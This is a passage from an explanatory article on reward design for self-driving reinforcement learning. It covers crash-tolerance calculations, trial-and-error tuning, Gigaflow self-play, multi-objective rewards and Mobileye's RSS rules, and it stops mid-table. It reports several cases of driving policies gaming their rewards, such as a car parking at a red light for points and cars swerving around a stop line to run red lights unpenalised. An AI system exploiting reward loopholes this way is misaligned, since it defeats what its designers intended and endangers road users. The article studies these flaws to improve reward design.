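The solution is *p* = 1/11, or one arrival for every ten crashes. If each crash happens halfway, one arrival and ten crashes cover 10 + (10 × 5) = 60 km, or 6 km per crash. At that rate, driving and staying parked score the same, so a car that crashed every 7 km would score better by driving.

When staying parked scores 0, Knox and colleagues' method gives

km per crash = (crash penalty ÷ arrival reward + 0.5) × route length

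To require one crash per million kilometres on the same route, the crash penalty has to be 9,999,950, or about 10 million. Only the ratio of the crash penalty to the arrival reward matters, so an arrival reward of 1 and a crash penalty of 100,000 would have the same effect.

The formula also shows how making a car more reliable at completing trips can make it less safe. If the designer keeps the crash penalty of 10 million but subtracts 100 for staying parked, so that the car completes more trips, driving and parking score equally at about one crash per 500,000 km. That is twice the previous break-even crash rate, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

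In the two remaining papers, the method gave 0.11 km per crash for a reward function for crossing junctions with blocked views and 1.02 km per crash for one that covers driving through crowds. For the second, the article prints a crash return of −515.71, but the 1.02 km figure follows from a return of about −2,342. For comparison, the team took the US rate of police-reported crashes for 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drinking above the legal limit, which gives about 2,000 km per crash. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that.

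The human figures are rough, since minor collisions often go unreported. One of the nine rewards was designed for a racing game, and the team says that reward should not be held to real-world standards. The two calculated indifference points come from routes of only about 20 and 40 metres. Counting each route as a whole kilometre would raise the figures to about 6 and 26 km, still far below 2,000.

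A large penalty in the code may be much smaller by the time the algorithm learns from it, because some algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. Knox lists clipping as a trap in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, with the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arrival. After clipping, the collision penalty is −1, the same size as the reward for arrival, and on a 10 km route the indifference point falls from about 10 million km per crash to 15 km.

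### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from learning?

A practical objection to penalties of this size is that they can stop a car from learning to drive. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is very large, standing still scores better than driving badly, so the algorithm learns to stand still and gathers no experience that could improve its driving. On this view, a lenient crash penalty is there to help training and doesn't indicate how much risk is acceptable.

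Knox and colleagues reply that a good starting policy can avoid the problem, because a car that rarely crashes has less to gain by standing still. Such a policy is easier to get now than when they wrote, since many systems learn from human driving before they learn from a reward. They also point out that no single lenient penalty is right for the whole of training, because the penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car generally has to rise as the car improves. Designers could therefore set the true penalty at a level suitable for real roads, start training with a much smaller one as temporary shaping, and raise it gradually to the true value.

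The reply answers the objection in principle, but the article doesn't include an experiment. The team says future work still needs to demonstrate that cars can learn under such a reward. Very large, rare penalties also cause statistical difficulties.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams behind the focus papers explained how they arrived at their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues worry that this fits the reward to one algorithm and one amount of training. A designer may test candidate rewards on short training runs and then train the final car for much longer, with unknown effects. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate for adjusting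 shaping terms kept separate from the true reward, and for correcting the reward when a car's behaviour reveals that the designer misunderstood part of the task.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested the worry experimentally, on a task much simpler than driving. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

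They trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect. A reward that works well in one training setup may therefore be a poor choice in another.

The researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

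Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was, without working out what the ratings would add up to. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at every step, even though the order of the ratings looks reasonable. The CARLA reward that taught cars to sit through green lights contained the same mistake, since it rewarded a car for being stopped at a red light and the car could stay there. A grid task with four numbers can't show how often driving researchers make this mistake, but a driving reward with ten terms gives them more opportunities to make it.

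### Pricing outcomes in money

Trial and error is common partly because there is no obvious way to weigh a jolt against a minute's delay. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. A drive's utility would be the change it causes in expected net profit across everyone affected. Non-financial outcomes would be priced based on what people would pay for them.

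In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Suppose a passenger at the left turn from the previous section would pay $20 to save an hour. Turning immediately saves 60 seconds, worth about 33 cents, but adds 10 collisions per million turns. If we ignore injuries and repairs, turning immediately is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 350 of those collisions is fatal. The calculation is crude, but a regulator can dispute each figure in it more easily than a weight that someone tuned until the car's driving looked right.

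Other outcomes were harder to define, let alone assign a value to. The team first tried to measure progress as the share of the route completed, but this has the same weakness as average route completion, described earlier. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips. The value of a partial trip depends on the passenger's purpose. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by being stranded than someone going for a snack, and the car probably doesn't know which passenger it has.

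Obeying the law can be measured in several units, including fines, time in court and perhaps time in prison. Adding up a driver's penalties also leaves out the cost to police and courts, but including that cost may count part of a collision twice. Passenger experience is even vaguer. A car that brakes late but safely can frighten its passengers without affecting collision statistics. Passengers could rate each ride, but self-reports are biased and constant surveys are a nuisance. The team suggests that repeat use of the service may be a better measure.

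Prices can set the weights in a sum, but they don't help if the reward shouldn't be a sum. The researchers mention that success might mean both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision, in which case no amount of progress should make up for a crash. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a designer who uses prices has to decide whose to use. Without some correction, the car would value a rich passenger's minute more than a poor pedestrian's.

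### Checking a reward before training

In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed still used plain or weighted sums. None of the papers adapted the reward to the driving context, nine left out comfort, and the reviewers found that the papers consistently overlooked costs such as fuel. At least six of the papers were also among the original 19, so the review is only partly independent evidence. The reviewers found only one method for validating rewards, the set of eight manual checks. They considered some of these checks, especially the search for loopholes, impractical for complex driving and suggested automatically generating dangerous scenarios instead.

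*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an earlier method that uses a computer to find environments likely to expose a bad reward, so that the designer can correct it. In simulations, the scenes it chose were more useful than random scenes or scenes that a rule of thumb rated as difficult. In one revealing scene, which a designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped, the self-driving car crashed on a fairly empty road with two human-driven vehicles.

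*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses software to search every state that a simplified model of the car and traffic can reach. The reward switches between modes. In normal driving, the scores for safety, progress and comfort all rise. When the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety score falls and the other two stop rising. The software can check that the weighted total is never above zero while the car is too close. In a simulated left turn, the checks took less than 20 seconds and helped Gu identify weights that let accumulated progress outweigh the penalty for danger. However, the obstacles followed fixed paths, and exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as the model grows. Any guarantee about the model also applies to real driving only as far as the model is accurate.

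The check on preference order is easier to extend. A designer can collect many pairs of drives, ask an expert which is better in each pair, and count how often the reward ranks the two drives the same way. The trajectory alignment coefficient turns these comparisons into a score from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could see the return of each example landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and results varied widely within them. Participants in both groups changed their weights more than 40 times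 on average, so the work remained laborious.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that the coefficient can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people really believe. It can also miss excessive tolerance for risk. The reward with +100 for arrival and −10 for a crash correctly ranks arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. It would therefore score a perfect 1 on those three drives, even though it tolerates a crash every 6 km. To catch this, the expert would also have to compare options that involve risk, such as staying parked versus taking a trip with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash.

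Language models can now automate the trial-and-error loop of writing and revising rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one such method, which screens each candidate reward before training by checking whether it ranks earlier successes above earlier failures. Most of the rewards these systems write are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

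### Two recent rewards

The reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives 200 for reaching the goal and −500 for a collision, and weights progress by 50. Its terms for lane position, heading and target speed count as shaping under the audit's definition.

To apply the tests, let *S* be the total that a flawless drive earns from progress and the other running terms. Like the audit, the calculation leaves out discounting. Arrival scores 200 + *S*, a crash halfway scores *S*/2 − 500, and a parked car scores 0, assuming it incurs no penalty for standing still. The crash therefore ranks below staying parked only if *S* is less than 1,000. In that case,

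route lengths per crash = (500 − *S*/2) ÷ (200 + *S*) + 0.5

If progress is the share of the route completed, *S* is about 50, and the indifference point is 2.4 route lengths per crash. If progress is in metres, a one-kilometre route earns about 50,000, and crashing scores higher than staying parked. Even with *S* at zero, the most demanding case, the indifference point is only three route lengths per crash, or 3 km on a one-kilometre route. With *S* at 50, the crash penalty would have to be about 500,000, a thousand times the present one, to match the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per crash on that route.

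The reward that Jaeger and colleagues proposed in 2025 does better on shaping, because it gives points mainly for completing the route. It still ranks some bad drives above staying parked. A car that runs a red light halfway along the route has gained up to 50 points, loses 1, and ends its drive with up to 49, while a parked car has 0. At the red light itself, though, stopping scores higher. Running the light loses the car that 1 point and the 50 it could still gain, while waiting for green loses it nothing if rewards are not discounted. The penalty is large enough to teach the car to stop at the light, but too small to make staying parked score higher than a drive in which the car is likely to run one.

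## Gigaflow: learning to drive by self-play with varied reward weights

Each reward in the audit had one set of weights, so a car trained on it could learn only one trade-off. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple that gives each driver its own randomly drawn weights. The policy learns by *self-play*, in which all the other road users are copies of the same policy. This method had earlier produced champion programs for chess and Go. The policy was trained without any human driving data.

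### The simulator

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The policy receives lists of lane points, road edges, traffic lights and nearby vehicles rather than camera images. The eight maps have 136 km of lanes in total, and Gigaflow stretches, shears and mirrors them into 128 variants. It places road users at random, without scripting merges or near misses, and gives each one a random destination with up to three waypoints on the way.

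Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour of computing, at under $5 per million km. A full training run takes just under ten days and covers 1.6 billion km. One small network of six million parameters controls every road user and learns from all of them. To make the traffic less orderly, Gigaflow occasionally hides other vehicles from up to 5% of drivers and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

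In Gigaflow, pedestrians and cyclists are essentially small vehicles with the same physics as cars. *SHRED* (2026), a successor, gives each type of road user its own physics, rewards and way of choosing goals.

### The reward, term by term

Every 0.3 seconds, each driver receives a reward equal to the sum of nine terms. The lane term has two parts, so the table has ten rows. In the formulas, *w* is the weight Gigaflow draws for that driver at the start of a drive. The last column gives the weights the team chose for a long test of the finished policy.

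| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of *w* in training | *w* in the long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 at each waypoint and at the destination | fixed | fixed |
| Collision | −(*w* + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −*w* | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Comfort | −*w* for each limit exceeded (forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk) | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lane direction | a penalty for facing against the lane, a tiny reward for facing along it | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
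| Lane centre | a penalty that grows with distance from the driver's preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.0038 |
| Forward motion | a small reward for moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | a small penalty per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Red light | −*w* for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Time | a tiny penalty per second, except when stationary | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

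Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but the terms for lane centre, forward motion and reversing would count as shaping in the audit.

The policy receives its own driver's weights as inputs, alongside the positions of other vehicles. It can therefore learn a different response to the same scene for each set of weights. A driver with a red-light weight of 1 stops, while one with a weight of 0.05 may drive through. The policy cannot see other drivers' weights or destinations, so it has to be prepared for any of them to drive recklessly.

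Some reward weights produce terrible drivers. A driver with a collision weight of 0.1 and a comfort weight of 0.1 loses 0.6 points for a crash at 5 m/s and about 0.67 points for two seconds of hard braking, so it scores higher by crashing unless the crash also prevents it from reaching a later goal. A very small number of drivers will drive against traffic.

Discounting can make a long red light not worth waiting for. With γ = 0.999, a reward a minute away keeps 82% of its value. A driver that expects 3 more points from the trip therefore loses about 0.54 by waiting a minute, but only 0.1 by waiting ten seconds. If its red-light weight is 0.3 and it can cross safely, it should wait ten seconds but not a minute, so the team kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training. The policy reacts only to the current scene, and it also waited at the much longer red lights in some tests.

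### Benchmarks and distance between incidents

The team tested a single trained policy on three outside benchmarks. On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, it had a driving score of 92 out of 100, compared with 83 for the best earlier planner the team ran. On nuPlan, which starts from real street scenes, it scored 93.8, up from a previous best of 92.2. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of scenarios, while a policy trained by imitation collided in 4.59%. The team examined all 187 Waymax collisions and judged that the policy had caused, and could have avoided, only five.

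The nuPlan result is less impressive than it looks, because a high score there is weak evidence of how well a car negotiates with others. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a rule-based planner that can only follow its lane and check for collisions scores 92.1 on the same scenes.

For the long test, the team put 50 copies in each world and gave each one the cautious weights in the table. The cars averaged over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between collisions or departures from the road. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is loose, because the other drivers in the simulation were all cautious copies and the cars did not have to recognise objects from camera images.

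The cautious weights would still fail the audit's check on risk tolerance. A trip with three waypoints earns 4 points. A crash at 15 m/s loses 4.5, so a car that crashes halfway, after two waypoints, ends with −2.5. Staying parked scores about 0. If a crash ends the trip and we ignore discounting and the small terms, driving and parking tie at 1.6 crashes per arrival, or roughly one crash per trip length driven.

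This lenient reward produces careful driving because a driver in Gigaflow can nearly always avoid a crash by giving up a few seconds, so even a small penalty is enough. The exact size of the penalty matters more when a car has to give up much more to stay safe, for example when it can only make progress by forcing its way into dense traffic.

### Behaviour without a reward of its own

The reward has no term for merging or giving way. The drivers still learned to take turns where lanes join (a zipper merge), to turn left across oncoming traffic and to clear gridlock. When something blocked the road, they made three-point turns or drove around the block. These habits probably developed because a driver that never lets anyone in will sometimes get stuck or hit, and so lose the points for reaching its destination.

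The cars needed a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 5 billion training steps, cars in the farthest lane usually failed to merge. After 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

Waymo's realism test measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded human driving. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the human recordings and 0.66 for the best method trained on human data. But cars that never move score 0.50, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. Gigaflow was weakest on speed, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.56 for the human recordings.

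### An attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed much of Gigaflow's recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a car. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. On CARLA's test routes, their driving scores were about 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

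Part of the gap came from the reward. The Gigaflow simulator penalises a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line spans only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around the line and drive through the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because Gigaflow and CARLA use different rules for when a car has entered the junction.

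The varied weights changed how the cars drove. Pairs of drivers who both had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a weight that low, and the other driver's weight made little difference. The weight on leaving the road mattered only when it was very low. Above 0.25, all drivers avoided the edge about equally well, which fits the idea that a small penalty is enough when drivers give up little to be safe.

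### Someone still has to choose the weights

Each Gigaflow driver maximises one weighted sum, and the weights vary only between drivers. The long test is therefore evidence that a fixed weighted sum can produce competent driving, at least in simulation. But varying the weights still leaves out options that no weights would select, such as the medium gap in the earlier left turn.

A car on the road also needs a particular set of weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose the weights for the long test by hand, and suggest that designers could instead tune them until the policy drives like a good human driver in recorded data. Designers would have to search over about a dozen numbers, but could try each combination without training a new network. Distelzweig and colleagues add that designers still have to choose the ranges from which the simulator draws weights in training.

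A car could change its weights during a drive, as it would need to for the ambulance at the left turn. The policy has no memory, so it would respond to the new weights at the next step, but the designer would still have to foresee situations like the ambulance.

Weights can also have unexpected effects. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network with varied weights and used it to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The aggressive driver had the most collisions, as intended. But the cautious one broke the comfort limits far more often than the normal one, because its low speed limit and large safety margin kept making it adjust its speed.

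### Leaving the reward as a vector

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* uses the vector rewards that Vamplew and colleagues defended. The algorithm learns to predict a separate return for each objective, and the user then states how much each one matters.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, built such a system for a simulated car that steers using camera images. The first of its five rewards covers the basic task, including avoiding collisions, staying on the road and following the route. Users can adjust the weights of only the other four, which are for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, so they cannot lower the collision penalty to get a sportier ride. Gigaflow's policy, by comparison, can be given a collision weight of zero.

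In training, the system draws random preferences for each drive. It also reuses old experience with other preferences, in effect estimating how good the same manoeuvre would have been for a different passenger, and penalises predictions that do not align with the stated preferences.

The study shows that a passenger can adjust a car's driving style without retraining. On a right turn, the car reached about 4.1 m/s when only speed counted and averaged around 2 m/s when only comfort counted. Its peak sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² for comfort and 4.2 m/s² for aggressiveness. But the car still drove poorly, completing only 57% of its routes on average with a driving score of 42, and the simulation ignored traffic lights.

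The main gain over Gigaflow is that people can inspect the separate predictions. Surmann and colleagues still use the preferences as weights. A designer could combine the predictions by another rule, such as counting only the larger of two penalties, as in the left-turn example, but training would have to suit that rule.

### How the terms change what a network attends to

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving networks with the same design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward subtracts 1 for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. The second also adds 0.2 for progress and subtracts 0.2 for leaving the route. The third adds terms for comfort and speeding, plus a penalty that grows from 0 to 0.2 as the time to collision falls from 1.5 seconds to zero.

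Each network has an attention layer, which divides a fixed amount of attention among 280 inputs, such as route points and nearby vehicles. The planned route received 7.1% of the attention under the basic reward, 33.5% under the second and 16.4% under the third. All three networks were about 97% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

In 16 of 26 scenarios, the third network also paid more attention to other vehicles in calm traffic than the second did. The researchers call this a "vigilance prior" and report an average increase of 151%, excluding the ten scenarios where the effect was absent or reversed. The 7.1% figure comes from only three scenarios. The researchers analysed just one network per reward, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

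Attention weights do not necessarily show what causes a decision, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge. Sisask and colleagues tested this more directly by removing stop lines from the input and checking whether the car drove differently.

### Conventions that only copies share

When two cars meet on a narrow road, both can keep left or both can keep right. Either convention works if both drivers follow it, and a reward for arriving safely is the same for both, so self-play may settle on one that people do not use.

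The Tartu team staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, whereas a human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter, so the copies of the policy were evidently using something else to determine who goes first.

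The reward had no term for giving way at these lines, and the team had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. Varying the reward weights did not solve the problem either, because although it exposed the policy to many driving styles, nothing made the human convention more likely than any other.

Distelzweig and colleagues measured how well policies trained by self-play drive among other kinds of traffic. They trained policies with a simple reward (reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road) and a complex one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. They tested both on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. With the simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times higher among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for following a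 lane and keeping a distance. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not steadily improve the results. The gap was even larger with the complex reward.

The researchers consider Gigaflow's varied weights an effective but expensive remedy. Gigaflow's low collision rate in Waymax supports this, since the other cars there also follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. But driving among those cars does not test whether a human would understand what the policy is about to do.

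### Adding a little human driving

Another remedy is to keep the policy close to human behaviour during self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) credits Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky with an early version in 2024, which used a small amount of human driving data. Their simulator was slow, and they trained on only 140 million steps from 200 scenarios. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour.

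Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, returned to small data with a much faster simulator. They first train a network to imitate a short sample of human driving, then freeze it. A second network learns by self-play, with +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It minimises

self-play loss + λ × average difference from the imitator's action probabilities

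where λ sets how strongly the imitator holds it back. The average covers situations that the new policy actually reaches, so the imitator also gives guidance in places where the human sample had no data.

The team tested the policies among replays of human traffic. The policy trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. With 30 minutes of human data the rate was 0.7%, and with three hours it was 0.6%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

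Human data improved some results, but with 30 minutes of it, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. Its overall score, the share of scenarios completed without colliding or leaving the road, barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.968. The replayed drivers cannot react to the car, so the test does not show how people would respond to it.

PlusAI (2026), which develops commercial self-driving trucks, says it also uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters with other drivers. A separate safety layer checks several candidate paths for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one, so the truck does not automatically do what the learned policy proposes.

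## Safety as a limit or a higher rank: Mobileye's rules and rulebooks

PlusAI's separate safety layer follows an older idea. Ten years earlier, three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, argued that designers should not leave safety to the reward at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, reasoned that a crash penalty large enough to make a car safe would also make its learning unreliable. (They later wrote the thought experiment about the cars that drive empty.)

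### Why a huge crash penalty makes learning unreliable

Their example is a car learning to overtake. A drive scores −*r* if there is an accident, and otherwise between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. If accidents have probability *p*, they lower the expected return by *p* × *r*. When *p* × *r* is tiny, the car may score better by overtaking recklessly and succeeding more often. So *r* has to be at least about 1/*p*, or a million, to keep accidents below one in a million drives.

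Such a penalty makes the return vary enormously from drive to drive. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly

variance ≈ *p* × *r*²

With *r* = 1/*p*, the variance comes to 1/*p*, or a million. The standard deviation is therefore 1,000, although every drive without an accident scores within one point of zero. Estimating a policy's average return to within about 0.1 would take 100 million drives. At one accident per billion drives, the probability Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have in mind, it would take 100 billion.

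Learning is harder than estimating one average, because the algorithm has to find which changes to the policy would raise that average. Most batches of practice drives contain no accident, so reckless driving appears to carry no penalty. The rare batch with an accident changes the policy sharply on the basis of that one drive. The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, but the baseline is just as hard to estimate. Any algorithm that learns only from returns needs about 1/*p* drives to encounter a single accident, where *p* is the probability of an accident per drive.

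The Gigaflow results show that this argument has limits. In that simulator, small penalties were enough to produce careful drivers, and the traffic included enough bad drivers to make crashes common early in training. The variance problem is worst when crashes in training are as rare as on real roads. But the argument still shows that a designer cannot count on the algorithm reaching a tolerable crash rate just because the penalty was set to match it.

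The 2016 solution split the policy into two parts. A learned part chooses what the researchers call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle indicating whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A second part, which does not learn, turns the desires into a cost function and searches for the path that minimizes it over the next second. The cost is still a weighted sum, but the search rejects any path, whatever its cost, that leaves the roadway or comes close to where another vehicle will be at about the same moment.

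The team tried this on a double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and many need to cross to the other. They started from human driving, then ran ten rounds of self-play. They call the result a demonstration and report no crash figures. The hard limits also depended on predictions of where other vehicles would go, so a wrong prediction could allow a collision. To guarantee safety, designers must first decide how badly the car should assume other drivers might behave.

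### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway cannot stop all of them from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore require only that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas.

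Mobileye wanted a safety guarantee that engineers could prove, because it considered road testing too slow. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

RSS has five rules:

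1. Keep far enough back not to hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when another driver wrongly takes your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule has the simplest formula. The worst case it allows for is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car, which has not yet reacted, is still accelerating. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

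gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's, ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it promises to apply afterwards, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates at 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

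| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Required gap | 43 m | 24 m |
| Gap in seconds at 20 m/s | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule that many people learn as new drivers, which would give 40 m at this speed.

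If the gap falls below the minimum, perhaps because another car has moved in, the rear car has until the end of its response time to react. It must then brake at least as hard as the minimum-gap calculation assumes it will, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is still too short. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works step by step through time. The car sets off only when the gap is safe, so a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. If the car starts the required braking at that moment, it stops in time, because the formula defines a safe gap as one long enough for that braking to work. The car then either regains a safe gap or stands still, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this proof, checked by a theorem-proving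 program, that covers only the forward direction.

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts in from the next lane, it has to stop drifting. If it doesn't, the other car must brake or steer away if it can do so without causing another crash. A car works out its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest one, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

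### The trade-off inside the parameters

None of these formulas contains a weight for arrival, but their parameters have much of the same effect. If every car in a lane were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, the lane would carry about 1,500 cars an hour at 20 m/s with the gentler braking and 2,500 with the harder. A car changing lanes between two others at the same speed needs a safe distance both in front and behind. If the same numbers apply to the driver behind, the car needs a space of about 91 m with the gentler braking and 53 m with the harder. In dense traffic, a car that waits for a 91 m space may miss its exit.

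The shorter gap commits the car to braking at 6 m/s² in an emergency, which is unpleasant for passengers and needs a good road surface. It also relies on the car in front braking no harder than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in five metres less than the formula assumed, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters set the balance between soundness and usefulness. If *B* were infinite, a car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for robots, humans and icy roads.

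Standards bodies have adopted the RSS model more readily than specific values for its parameters. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS's definitions of minimum distance, dangerous situation and proper response. The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. Intel maintains an open software library for RSS, and its *Parameter Discussion* describes the library's default values as suggestions that anyone may dispute.

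Several teams have used recorded traffic to estimate RSS parameters. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety based on Naturalistic Driving Data*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, proposes a way to fit them to how people drive. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a traffic-prediction system, replaces fixed acceleration and braking limits with estimates from data, partly to reduce excessive caution. Fitting the model to human habits should help a car keep up with traffic, but it also weakens the safety guarantee, since people often follow too closely to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

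*Vision Zero* (2019) argues that a version of RSS built into human-driven cars could eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. The guarantee holds only when every driver complies, which is a large assumption because a car that keeps a 43 m gap leaves room for others to move in.

### Rulebooks

RSS defines what a car must not do, but it doesn't specify how to choose among the remaining paths or what to do when every path breaks some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues address both problems in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

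Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent speeding by the car's highest speed over the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as it can. A rulebook forbids no path, because sometimes every available path breaks a rule.

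The designer then ranks the rules, but two rules may share a rank or have no ranking relative to each other. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *y* breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly than *x* does.

One of their examples, adapted here to a van that has stopped beside a solid line, has four paths.

| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the van? | Length |
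|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pull up behind the van | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes | second |
| C: cross the line and pass | no | yes | no | third |
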